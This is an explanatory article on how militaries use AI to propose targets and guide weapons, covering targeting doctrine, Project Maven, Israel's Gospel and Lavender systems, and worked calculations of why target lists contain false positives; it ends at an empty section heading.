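# AI that proposes military targets and AI that follows a target after the strike command

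## How a military target is chosen, approved and struck

Armed forces use artificial intelligence at two points in an attack. During planning, software searches intelligence data for people, buildings and equipment that might be worth striking and proposes targets to the humans who decide. After a human has chosen a target and ordered the strike, other software tracks the target and steers the weapon to it. The phrase "AI targeting" covers both kinds of software, although they fail in different ways.

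An intelligence unit might run software over satellite images, intercepted calls and vehicle movements, and the software might mark a three-storey building as a probable command post. The building then goes onto a list of candidates for attack. Its entry is a target proposal (military manuals also say "nomination"), meaning a candidate that software or an analyst puts before the people who decide whether to attack. If the building is in fact a clinic, the proposal is a false positive, meaning a civilian person or object wrongly marked as a military target. Staff may have hours or weeks to notice the error before anyone fires.

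The other example is a drone. Its operator sees an armoured vehicle on a screen, marks it and orders the attack. This human order to attack a particular target is the strike command, and after it the crew releases the weapon or commits it to the attack. Over the last few hundred metres, the radio link fails and software on board takes over. It follows the marked vehicle from one camera frame to the next (target tracking) and steers the drone through the last part of its flight (terminal guidance). If smoke briefly hides the vehicle, the software has to find it again (re-acquisition). The software did not choose the vehicle, but if it locks onto a bus when the smoke clears, there are only seconds left to stop the drone and perhaps no working link through which to do it.

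Three terms for such systems recur in the literature. A decision-support system informs or recommends, and leaves both the decision and the act to a human. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, by the former US deputy secretary of defence Work (2021), distinguishes the two kinds of weapon by whether the target is chosen before a human activates the weapon (semi-autonomous) or afterwards (autonomous). By these definitions, the building software is a decision-support system and the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, at least while it follows the vehicle that the operator marked.

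The two kinds of AI also differ in how an error leads to harm. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, call the risk from decision support indirect, because a false identification causes harm only if a human believes it and acts on it. The risk from an autonomous weapon is direct, because the weapon attacks whatever it has misidentified unless something intervenes. The drone carries both risks. A human judged the target and could have caught a bad choice, but after the link has failed, nobody can catch a mistake in following the target.

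### From aims to an approved target

Militaries call this sequence the targeting cycle. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condense several published doctrines into four phases: commanders set aims, staffs find and list targets and work out how to attack them, forces carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divide the same work into six phases, chiefly because they split the finding and listing into three. In practice, staffs run several phases at once. The manuals describe how staffs should work, which is weaker evidence of how they actually work in a particular war.

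Senior leaders set the aims. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, on which every member state has a representative, approves broad target sets such as air defences or military supplies. The commander of the joint force then issues guidance on which targets matter most, what counts as sufficient identification, what forces may do to the targets, and who may approve targets in the commander's place. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, which is based on doctrine and conversations with more than fifty practitioners, Ekelhof (2018) infers that target selection begins before the formal process does. She also cites a US Air Force warning that staff caught up in the daily routine can lose sight of the aims and simply work through the target list.

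Analysts next take the enemy apart on paper. An air-defence network, for instance, consists of radars, missile sites and airfields, together with the fuel and communications that keep them running. Analysts ask how much the network depends on each part, how quickly the enemy could repair it and how hard it would be to damage. This can take many months, and Ekelhof thinks that it should preferably begin in peacetime. Each promising person or object gets an electronic folder of intelligence, planning and legal information, and in time a place on the list of candidates. A target proposal enters the cycle here, whether a person or a program produced it. (US staffs use the word "nomination" twice: for this first entry, and again much later, when a commander asks for a strike on an already checked target within a given period.)

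Vetting checks the intelligence behind the proposal, such as whether a building really serves the enemy in the way the folder records, and whether it still does. Under the US manual, vetting is optional. The commander can ask the intelligence agencies for it where the risk of mistaking a target's function is high, or where the target may also have a civilian use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argue against vetting every candidate, saying it would strain the agencies and leave too few analysts for the risky cases. The agencies advise the commander, who is not bound by their answers. NATO leaves vetting to its member nations and has its own step, called quality control, in which intelligence staff assess the accuracy of the supporting intelligence.

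Ekelhof is stricter than the US manual, writing that staff need to vet all targets before anyone nominates them for attack because skipping this step could lead to mistaken attacks and breaches of the law of war. The disagreement grows when software proposes the targets, since a system that proposes more of them adds to the workload that the US manual tries to limit.

Validation is a separate step, led by operations staff, to decide whether the force should attack a target and whether it is allowed to, assuming the intelligence is right. In NATO, the commander or a delegate chairs a validation board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board checks each candidate target against the commander's aims, the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may use force) and the law of war. Legal advisers review the targets and can ask for more intelligence, but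 the commander remains responsible for the decision. NATO also wants a formal record of the decision-making and the advice the commander received.

Three rules of the law of war do most of the work in the legal review:

- Distinction allows attacks on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives, and forbids attacks on other civilians and on civilian objects.
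- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- Precautions oblige the attacker to do everything feasible to check beforehand that the target is a lawful military objective (verification), to choose means and methods that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the civilian harm excessive.

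Validated targets go onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if some limit applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, schools, religious sites, neutral embassies and other protected places. NATO cautions that calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack, and that someone has to make a legal assessment before any engagement.

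The choice of weapon and the estimate of civilian harm come next and are made together, because each depends on the other. Specialists work out which munitions, and how many, would do the desired damage. Trained and certified analysts then estimate the harm to people and property nearby, and may suggest a different weapon, angle or time of strike to reduce it. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, US procedure sends the decision up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. NATO uses the American method. In both the US and NATO manuals, the estimate is an aid to the commander's judgement of proportionality, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding a strike by a mechanical or numerical process alone.

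The commander has the authority to approve targets. The air, land, sea and special-operations commands submit the targets they want attacked, staff merge these into one draft list in order of priority, and the commander accepts, rejects or amends it. The list may well contain more targets than the force can attack in the period it covers, so staff draw a line where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out. The force may still skip a target above the line or attack one below it.

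### From approval to impact

After the target list is approved, the component commands assign aircraft, guns or ships and write the tasking orders. The unit that receives an order plans its mission in detail and checks again whether the target still serves the commander's aims and whether its recorded location is right.

US doctrine divides what follows into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sensors detect something of interest. Operators fix its position and confirm its identity, then keep watching it. In the "target" step, staff validate the target, review legal and other restrictions, estimate civilian harm and choose a way to attack. For a target that has already been through the boards, these steps mostly confirm earlier decisions, though they can also lead to a change or cancellation.

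The strike command comes in the engage step, when an authorized commander orders the attack. The crew must receive and understand the order before releasing the weapon. Checks of the target's identity continue during the attack in case the situation changes. The people who carry out the strike have their own legal duties, and under NATO doctrine, approval of a target at a higher level does not relieve lower commanders of theirs.

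Doctrine's "track" step covers more than the target tracking on board the drone. It begins as soon as sensors have a definite fix on the target, before any strike command, and lasts until someone has determined the effect of the attack. It is meant to keep the commander informed and may involve several aircraft and other sensors. If the watchers lose the target, they generally have to fix its position again and may have to repeat the search. The drone's tracking software keeps the marked vehicle in view so that the guidance can steer toward it. What Work calls a fire-and-forget munition homes in on the chosen target or aimpoint by itself after launch.

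In the last stage of the cycle, assessment, analysts establish whether the weapon hit, what damage it did and whether to recommend another attack. Their findings feed into the next round of aims and target lists. The feedback on civilian harm is less dependable. Ekelhof points out that such harm may not be visible from the air and can take an investigation on the ground to establish. A force that cannot reach the site may therefore keep working from a wrong assumption about what it hit.

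### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The full procedure takes time that forces do not always have. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that staff know about and plan for in advance. They may schedule the attack for a fixed hour, or prepare it and wait for the target to appear. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that come up during an operation, too late for normal planning, usually within the current 24 hours. Some of these targets were already known but not scheduled for attack, and others were unexpected.

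The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standards of diligence for deliberate and dynamic targets, but accept that staff may know less about a dynamic target when the attack goes ahead. Steps that boards and working groups otherwise carry out over a long period happen quickly within the "target" step. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can sometimes detect a target and attack it after a much shorter approval process. Commanders may also accept more danger to civilians for the sake of speed. The manual's example is a strike on an enemy's weapons of mass destruction during a major campaign.

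NATO excludes close combat and self-defence from its targeting procedures, and uses the term "combat engagement" for attacks too immediate for either deliberate or dynamic targeting. An operator who marks a vehicle near the front line may often be in that position, with no folder, board or formal estimate of civilian harm. The law of war still applies, but one person or a small crew has only moments to make the judgements that a headquarters would share among several staffs.

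### Where AI enters the sequence

Blanchard and Bruun find uses for decision support in all four phases, though they consider its use at the level of overall aims more an aspiration than a working practice. Autonomous weapons and the software that steers a semi-autonomous weapon to its target operate only in the execution phase.

| Point in the cycle | Kind of system | What the AI does |
| --- | --- | --- |
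| Setting aims | Decision support | Supports war games that may influence aims indirectly |
| Finding and listing targets | Decision support | Proposes and ranks targets, for example by comparing a person's habits with those of known suspects |
| Choosing weapons, estimating civilian harm | Decision support | Suggests munitions; could map critical infrastructure near the target |
| Execution, before the strike command | Decision support | Locates and follows potential targets; indicates which weapons are available |
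| Execution, after the strike command | Semi-autonomous weapon | Tracks the chosen target and guides the weapon to it |
| Execution, after activation | Autonomous weapon system | Selects a target and attacks it |
| Assessment | Decision support | Helps to estimate the damage |

The international debate has focused on weapons. Ekelhof thinks this focus is misplaced, because staffs select many of the targets during planning, before any weapon is launched. She estimates that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting. That figure can only be a loose measure of effort, and it does not show where in the process people make the decisive judgements. The sequence of steps in deliberate targeting supports her argument, because other people have proposed, checked and approved the target by the time a crew receives its order. Her argument fits dynamic targeting less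 well, because the same crew may find, identify and attack the target.

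## AI that proposes targets during planning

Software that proposes targets takes over part of the intelligence work that Ekelhof estimates makes up most of targeting. One product may combine several techniques. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists image recognition, signal and text analysis, and language models, and warns that criticism of one kind of system may not apply to another. Armies classify many details of these programs, so any public account relies partly on educated guesses, and Wood and colleagues admit that theirs does too.

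Blanchard and Bruun distinguish between describing a situation, forecasting what will happen and recommending what to do. A program is describing when it flags a lorry in a satellite image, and recommending when it puts the lorry on a list for attack. There are several steps between flagging the lorry and listing it.

### From sensor data to a candidate

Image recognition is often the first step. Developers train a model on many pictures in which people have labeled the objects of interest, and the model learns which patterns of pixels go with each label. Given a new satellite image or drone video, the model outlines anything that resembles a type of object it was trained to recognize, such as a missile launcher, and scores how strong the resemblance is.

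The choice of classes limits what the model can identify. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, gave an early example in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). Microsoft found subclasses too hard and settled for "people" and "vehicles", although the project had aimed to tell men, women and children apart. An object might cover only three pixels. The algorithms could not tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, as practised human screeners could. Manson says the algorithms have since improved.

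A detection gives a vehicle's location and class, but not who uses it or why. To find that out, software combines the image with other records. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform marketed by the US data company Palantir, as combining satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social-media posts. It alerts users when incoming data meet rules they have set. Another company, Primer, sells software that picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, then translates and summarises it. These descriptions come largely from the companies' marketing. The hard part of combining sources is deciding which records belong together, since a phone number, a name in an informer's report and a third-floor flat may or may not relate to the same man.

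### Scores and thresholds

Once software has joined the records, it can score each person or place by likeness to known targets. Human Rights Watch (2024), in an analysis of Israeli systems, describes a method called positive-unlabeled learning. The positive examples are people the army already suspects of belonging to an armed group. Everyone else is unlabeled, including civilians and undiscovered fighters. An algorithm looks for traits that set the suspects apart, then searches the rest of the population for people who share them. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, head of Israel's signals-intelligence Unit 8200, gives an idea of the traits, such as being in a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phone or address.

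A little algebra shows what such a score can mean. Let x stand for a person's recorded traits. The army knows whom it has labelled, so a model can estimate P(labelled | x), the chance that a person with those traits is already on file as a suspect. What the army wants is P(member | x), the chance that such a person really belongs to the group. Suppose that every label is correct, and that every member, whatever his habits, has the same chance c of being on file. Then:

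P(labelled | x) = c × P(member | x)

Dividing by c gives the share of people with certain traits who are members. If the army has found a fifth of all members (c = 0.2) and has labelled 10 per cent of people with those traits as members, then half of the people with those traits are members.

Both assumptions are hard to meet. An army that found its suspects mainly through phone calls will overrate people who make many calls and underrate members who avoid phones. Wrong labels also spread to people who behave like those mislabelled. Fortune (2024), relaying Israeli intelligence sources, reports that the training data for the Israeli system Lavender included some civil defence workers, so the system would treat their habits as signs of militancy.

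A score measures how closely a person resembles people already under suspicion. A score of 80 out of 100 means an 80 per cent chance of membership in an armed group only if someone has checked the scores against cases where the truth is known. Under the law of war, whether a person may be targeted depends on whether they belong to an armed group or take a direct part in the fighting, and a habit such as changing phones is at most weak evidence of either.

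People choose the threshold, which is the score above which a person or building goes onto the list. For example, if 2,000 people score above 90 and 10,000 score above 70, lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 makes the list five times as long without any new information about the people on it. The 8,000 added people resemble the known suspects less than the first 2,000 do. Raising the threshold removes the weaker cases, but also any real fighters whose habits are unusual. According to the reports that Human Rights Watch reviewed, Israeli officers set the threshold for Lavender.

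### Ranking, weapons and drafting

A program can rank candidates by confidence score or by how much their loss would hurt the enemy. The two rankings may differ widely, because a suspected command bunker can be both the most valuable target on a list and the least certain. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders using the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, can list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance.

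Software then matches targets with weapons. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and suggests routes of attack and munitions. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises newspaper reports that the weapon recommendations account for stock levels and past performance against similar targets. The same reports mention automated reasoning about the legal grounds for a strike, a judgement that doctrine assigns to commanders and their legal advisers.

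Language models work on text. They can summarize intercepts and reports, draft briefings, and let an analyst query the database in plain English, but they add no new observations. They are useful because they save reading time, which also means that an analyst who relies on the summary may never see the original report.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began as an attempt to cope with drone video. Work, then deputy secretary of defence, set up its team in April 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) reported that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the team, considered adding 1,000 intelligence analysts unrealistic. The first software sorted footage from the Middle East and looked for possible militant hideouts. Google, an early partner, left after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Palantir later built the interface, and Microsoft,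 Amazon Web Services and others supplied the AI models behind it. Manson likens the result to a "Google Earth for war", a map that shows each dot's coordinates and elevation and marks it as friend or foe.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps turned this into a tool for planning strikes. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, soldiers and programmers worked through the whole sequence together. Algorithms highlighted images for analysts to review, the software sent a strike request up the chain of command and then to a firing unit, and damage reports returned to the same system. The developers revised the software in 90-day cycles. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they could have it improved quickly.

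The war in Ukraine provided practice against real military objects. From 2022 the United States passed Ukraine what it called "points of interest". It avoided the word "target" so as not to become a direct participant in the war. In one case Manson recounts, Ukrainian forces hit a suspected mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans told them about it.

The system has since grown to more than 179 data feeds and more than 25,000 US military accounts, according to Manson's figures in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was added in late 2024, though the Pentagon has since barred the company in a dispute over permitted uses.

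Several figures for Maven's speed are in circulation, and they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 20 staff against more than 2,000 | People in an exercise targeting cell, against staff behind a cell in the 2003 Iraq war | Probasco, from interviews and observation |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | An army goal for choosing and dismissing targets | Probasco |
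| 1,000 targets a day, later 5,000 | What the system could process before and after the addition of language models | Manson, in GZERO Media |
| About 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Targets struck on the first day of the 2026 Iran campaign | US military announcement |
| More than 13,000 targets in 38 days | Targets struck in the Iran campaign | White House, in Klare |

The comparison of 20 staff with 2,000 measures how efficiently staff moved targets through the process, but not how often they picked the right ones. The 18th Airborne matched the Iraq cell's performance in exercises, which ended with live fire at practice targets. The two headcounts may also not be comparable, because the 20 people worked in the cell itself, whereas the Iraq cell "benefitted from" 2,000 people who may not all have worked in it. A large saving in labour is still plausible because much of the older process was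 manual.

The rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day is a reporter's figure for processing capacity. Processing could mean anything from sorting a detection to preparing a complete proposal, so the figure is a poor guide to how many targets a commander would accept. US forces struck an average of roughly 340 targets a day in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, which began on 28 February 2026. If the capacity figure is even roughly right, aircraft, munitions and human approval limited the pace of the strikes more than the supply of candidate targets did.

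Officials have confirmed that the software was used in that campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US forces in the region, said in March that AI tools helped his staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", and Stanley described going from identifying a target to acting on it within one system. In Klare's account, neither official said how many of the struck targets software had proposed. According to The Decoder's summary of a Washington Post report, the system suggested hundreds of targets, each with coordinates and a priority. Manson cautions that the 1,000 strikes of the first day were "not exclusively down to AI". Many of those targets probably came from lists that staff had prepared before the war, since an opening attack is the standard case for deliberate targeting.

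Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that one person had planned twice as many targets in two weeks as 50 to 100 people had planned in six months for the 2003 Iraq war. Taken literally, this is more than a thousandfold gain in weekly output per person. Palantir sells the system, so his claim needs independent support before anyone relies on it.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's best-known systems are Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which deals with buildings and other physical objects, and Lavender, which deals with people. The evidence about them comes from official statements, officers who spoke or wrote in identifiable roles, and anonymous intelligence personnel.

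The Israeli army (IDF) officially describes Gospel as a system that combines data from separate sources and suggests objects that an analyst might examine for a link to an armed group. The IDF (2024) says the analyst must check the basis of each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. In November 2023, however, the army's spokesperson made a bolder claim, crediting Gospel with automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", as +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* reported.

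Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an on-the-record interview that the army had at times created 50 targets in Gaza in a year, whereas in the May 2021 operation "the machine" had produced 100 new ones a day. He was describing a targeting division with hundreds of officers and soldiers as well as AI, so the daily figure measures the combined output of people and software.

Seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, speaking anonymously, told +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call that Gospel recommends attacks on the private homes of suspected militants, including junior ones. One who had worked in the targeting division compared it to a factory in which superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

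The army's totals are consistent with targets being supplied faster. It reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day, compared with 1,500 in 11 days in 2021, or about 140 a day. These totals do not show how many targets came from Gospel. The same investigation reports that commanders had relaxed the limits on bombing homes and high-rise buildings, which would have lengthened the target list whatever software the army used.

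What is known about Lavender depends more heavily on anonymous testimony. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reports the accounts of six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the system marks suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, down to the lowest ranks. According to Fortune's summary of the reporting, the army trained it on photographs, phone data, communication patterns and social-media connections, and it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. At its peak the list held as many as 37,000 people marked as suspects for possible air strikes, but that figure does not show how many of them the army attacked. Israel estimated Hamas's membership at about 30,000, according to +972 Magazine, so the list must have reached well beyond commanders.

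Part of the method has a firmer source, a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200. The presentation was about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch took its description of positive-unlabeled learning from this talk and believes the tool was either Lavender or a system with the same underlying technology. In a book published under a pen name, Sariel argued for a machine that would relieve the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

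In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the IDF may attack. The IDF later added that analysts may not identify a person as a target solely because he is in the database.

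Abraham's anonymous sources also said that officers approved the bombing of people whom the software had marked as suspects, so both they and the army allow for a human step before a strike. They disagree about how much checking that step involved. The sources said that in the first weeks the army relied almost completely on Lavender and did not require officers to examine the underlying intelligence, whereas the army says its rules require an independent check.

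The denial of any attempt at prediction is harder to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, unless the speaker was describing a different tool or one the army had since abandoned. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully check the reported claims without access to the systems. The current evidence that Israel built such a scoring tool is fairly strong, but the claim that officers deferred almost entirely to it depends on the anonymous accounts.

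The press investigations also describe a separate program, "Where's Daddy?", which alerts operators when a marked person's phone enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function. The program tracks a person before the strike command to help staff decide when to attack, and it does not steer a weapon.

Israel has since used AI for other parts of planning. Colonel Rotem Beshi, who heads the army's data unit, said a system called LOCHEM managed the planning of strikes on Iran and helped set priorities, according to All Israel News' *AI boosted Israeli Air Force capabilities during Iran war*.

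### The military case for these systems

The volume of data is the least disputed argument for using AI to propose targets. The IDF says that it faces tens of thousands of militants who hide among civilians, and that the relevant evidence is scattered across aerial images, intercepted communications, informers' reports and captured documents. Even a critical source in +972 Magazine said that Gospel handles more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could. An army without such software leaves much of what it collects unexamined, including information that might clear a suspect.

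Speed matters most for targets that move. A mobile missile launcher may be gone within the hour, and a proposal that arrives after it has left is useless. US officials also value the ability to turn damage reports into a new target list within minutes, which Klare explains as a way to stop Iran from rebuilding its forces. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli air force ran out of targets of military value after days or weeks. Software can propose more targets for a commander who wants to continue, but they may not be worth attacking, since the most valuable ones tend to be on the list already.

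The claim that these tools reduce harm to civilians is more contested. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, persuaded one AI company's leaders to take part by arguing that better information would make strikes more precise. The Israeli army told the Washington Post (reprinted in the NZ Herald) that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate.

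Software could plausibly help planners estimate who is inside or near a building. These estimates take time, and software can make them for every target and update them as people move. Israel appears to have built a system like this. It tracked more than a million phones to see how much of the population had left each of 620 blocks in Gaza, and officers told journalists that the results influenced what actions they could take in an area and which weapons they used.

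The quality of such an estimate depends on the data. Human Rights Watch found what seemed to be data from this system in the code of an army website, and the population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Phone-mast data locate people only roughly. After Israel cut the power lines, many residents could not charge their phones, so a crowded block might have looked empty. Even a good estimate protects civilians only if commanders act on it. One source told +972 Magazine that under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", staff could attack every target whose file listed five or fewer expected civilian deaths. The army says it assesses each strike individually.

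RUSI thinks the evidence from Gaza suggests that AI improved the speed of targeting more than its accuracy. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, notes that many claims that military AI is effective remain untested. A proper test would compare civilian harm per strike with and without the software, under the same limits on permitted harm. The war in Gaza does not provide this comparison if the army loosened its limits while it was producing targets faster, as the anonymous officers say.

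## Why a list of proposed targets contains errors

A civilian building may end up on a target list because of a fault in the image software, in the records behind it or in the army's own definition of a target. More training images will fix some of these faults but not others.

### Kinds of error

The simplest error is a wrong label, such as when the software mistakes a farmer's water tanker for a military fuel lorry. Labels tend to be wrong when a scene differs from the model's training images. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book on Project Maven, the algorithms struggled in Ukraine with snow and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images.

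A person can also be misidentified even when the label is correct. For example, software may correctly locate a suspect's phone in a flat, although he gave the phone to his brother a month ago. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a possible case from the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle near the raid that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If his account is true, the software detected the vehicle correctly, but people drew the wrong conclusion about the men inside.

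Mistranslation can also cause people to be misidentified. On Democracy Now!, the AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf cited an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models on intercepted Arabic. By her account, a model mistranslated a word meaning something like "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list.

Old data cause a different problem, because the record was correct when an analyst entered it. A barracks may become a school while the database still lists it as a barracks, as reportedly happened before the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. A better image model doesn't prevent this error if the coordinates come from the old record and nobody checks a new image.

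Some categories are too wide, such as the one that included civil defence workers in Lavender's training data. A check that uses the same definition will mark the resulting entries as correct. Definitions can be just as loose after a strike. The Intercept (2019) reported that the US military classed one of the dead in Somalia as a terrorist, although the person was apparently not "associated with al Shabaab", the armed group the US was fighting.

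Finally, an attack may be unlawful even if every fact in the folder is right. A list may correctly identify someone as a soldier, but the law of war protects him if he is surrendering. A genuine command post may be so close to a full hospital ward that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Such entries are not false positives, so a list could contain them and still have a precision (the share of proposed targets that really are military targets) of 100 per cent.

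### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Software examines 100,000 buildings and vehicles, of which 2,000 are military. It finds 90 per cent of the military ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 98,000. The list then holds 1,800 military objects and 980 non-military ones, so its precision, the share of listed objects that are military, is 1,800 out of 2,780, or about 65 per cent. The software misses the other 200 military objects.

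Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because civilian candidates outnumber military ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. A vendor could truthfully call this software 98.8 per cent accurate, since it classifies 98,820 of the 100,000 candidates correctly, but software that never flagged anything would score 98 per cent.

In general, let p be the share of candidates that are military, r the share of those that the software finds, and f the share of civilian candidates that it wrongly flags. Then:

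precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

| Case (invented) | Military objects in 100,000 | Found (r) | Wrongly flagged (f) | True targets listed | False targets listed | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 2,000 | 90% | 1% | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |
| Military objects rarer | 500 | 90% | 1% | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| Rarer still | 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Lower threshold | 2,000 | 95% | 3% | 1,900 | 2,940 | 39% |
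| Higher threshold | 2,000 | 70% | 0.2% | 1,400 | 196 | 88% |

In the two cases with rarer military objects, the software is as good as at the start, but the list gets worse because a smaller share of the objects are military. This could happen as the attacker destroys the known targets, or when an army extends the search from a garrison town to a city. If analysts first narrow the search to places where half of the objects are military, the same software produces a list that is about 99 per cent correct. A test on a range full of tanks can therefore make software look far more dependable than it would be over a city.

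Lowering the threshold adds 100 true targets and 1,960 false ones, so about one in twenty of the added entries is military. A commander who lowers the threshold because the list is running short gets a much longer list of mostly civilian objects. Raising the threshold removes most of the false targets, but the software misses 600 military objects instead of 200, and some of the missed objects may be firing at the commander's own troops.

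### Why one fault repeats

Errors cluster because the software applies one learned pattern to every candidate. If errors were independent, the number of false targets in the starting case would rarely differ from 980 by more than about 60. But suppose the training pictures included no bakeries with fuel tanks in the yard, and the model classifies such bakeries as ammunition stores. A region with 400 of them could add 400 false targets. An outdated map or a mistranslated word can likewise cause errors in every entry that depends on it.

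Human analysts also share faults, since they work from the same files and definitions. But two people sometimes disagree about the same picture, which warns of a possible error. A second copy of the same model provides no such warning, and a different model trained on the same pictures may not either. Agreement between two data sources is also weaker evidence if both come from the same old record.

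The software's confidence score may not reveal its errors. Air Force Times reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but gave its answers a confidence score of 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Requiring a higher score would probably not have removed the errors, because the wrong answers had high scores too.

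Developers can repair a shared fault everywhere at once, much as the 18th Airborne Corps could have an algorithm improved when the weather changed. But someone has to notice the fault first, and a reviewer who sees one mistaken target at a time, such as a bakery, may not.

### What is known about Maven's accuracy

The best-known figures for Maven are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times' account of the data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

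These percentages concern only the labelling of objects. They do not cover mistaken identities, outdated records or unlawful targets, and they do not show how often Maven flagged something where there was nothing military. The rate of these false flags matters more than the gap between human and machine. If the published rates are read as the share of military objects found, then in the invented example 84 per cent gives a precision of 63 per cent and 60 per cent gives 55 per cent. With 90 per cent of military objects found, cutting the false flags from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise precision from 65 per cent to 95 per cent.

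Maven has also changed over time. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) cites Manson's book, in which the first generation of models scored below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions and at times below 10 per cent. The 2024 figures look better, though the two sets may not measure the same thing. Current models may well be better still. Manson told NPR (2026) that she had heard the claim that the system's errors can be kept in check rather well, and that she thought the system needed continual testing.

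Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. His company's drones are a different product from Maven, and he gave no test data. Still, his remark fits the view of the Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US military academy, that algorithms can search on a larger scale than people but are not necessarily more accurate.

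### The 10 per cent figure for Lavender

The error rate for Lavender comes from Abraham's anonymous sources. They said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The same sources said the army then gave sweeping approval for using the list.

The 10 per cent is a share of the people on the list, so it corresponds to a precision of 90 per cent and is not comparable with Maven's 60 per cent. If it held for all 37,000 people whom the system marked at its peak, about 3,700 of them had no such affiliation. Gaza had roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, so wrongly flagging fewer than two civilians in every thousand would have produced that total. As in the invented example, even a low rate of false positives produces many errors when most of the people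 screened are civilians.

A random sample of several hundred is large enough to estimate the rate to within a few percentage points. But the checkers judged affiliation, presumably from the same kind of intelligence that had gone into the scores, so an error in the underlying files could have misled both the software and the checkers. Hamas also ran Gaza's civil administration, so a person could be affiliated with it without belonging to its armed wing. The share of people on the list whom the army could lawfully attack may therefore have been lower than 90 per cent. The sample also covered the list at only one threshold. If officers later lowered the threshold, the added names were probably wrong more often than those in the sample.

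### Language models as target selectors

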